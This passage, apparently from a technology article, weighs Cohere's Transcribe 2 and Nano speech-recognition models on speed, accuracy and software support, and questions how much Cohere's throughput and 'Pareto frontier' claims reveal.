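It should also need far less computation, which quantization doesn't reduce. If the time fell in proportion to the number of parameters, an 8-bit version on the Ryzen would take about 0.04 seconds per second of audio instead of 0.19, or two and a half minutes per hour of audio instead of 11. The real improvement may be smaller, because some of the work, such as computing the spectrogram, doesn't shrink with the model.

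Nano is less accurate than Transcribe 2, making about three errors on FLEURS for every two that Transcribe 2 makes. A user with around three gigabytes to spare could choose between Nano at 16 bits and Transcribe 2 at 4 bits. The 4-bit model would be slower. It might well be more accurate, but a test on a single clip, like OpenASR's, is too small to show this. Nano seems the better choice for dictating short messages on a phone, but there is little reason to accept its extra errors when transcribing an important interview on a computer with an 8-gigabyte graphics card.

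In the key points of its announcement, Cohere says that Transcribe 2 and Nano set a new "Pareto frontier" for offline processing, which means that no competing model is both faster and more accurate. A model can meet that standard without being the fastest or the most accurate. Cohere also says that both models have state-of-the-art throughput on vLLM. The key points don't include an RTFx, processor, batch size or recording length for either claim, so a phone user can't work out from them how long a sentence will take to transcribe.

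Both claims concern throughput, where Nano has strong competition. Reson8 reports that Rumble-2-Flash, which has 0.5 billion parameters, reaches an RTFx of over 7,000 with full batches, or about half a second for an hour of audio. A phone processes one sentence at a time and can't fill a batch, so its users would learn more from a measured waiting time on a named device.

Software support was also incomplete at release. Cohere promised broad compatibility from the first day and named the dictation apps Superwhisper, Handy and Spokenly. But on 7 December, Local Model Watch didn't find the new architecture in the supported-model lists of vLLM, llama.cpp or MLX's language-model package. The last two are popular for running models on personal computers. The site cautions that a missing entry doesn't prove that a model won't run. Cohere Labs has published a separate version of Nano for vLLM, which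 may work without an entry in the main list.
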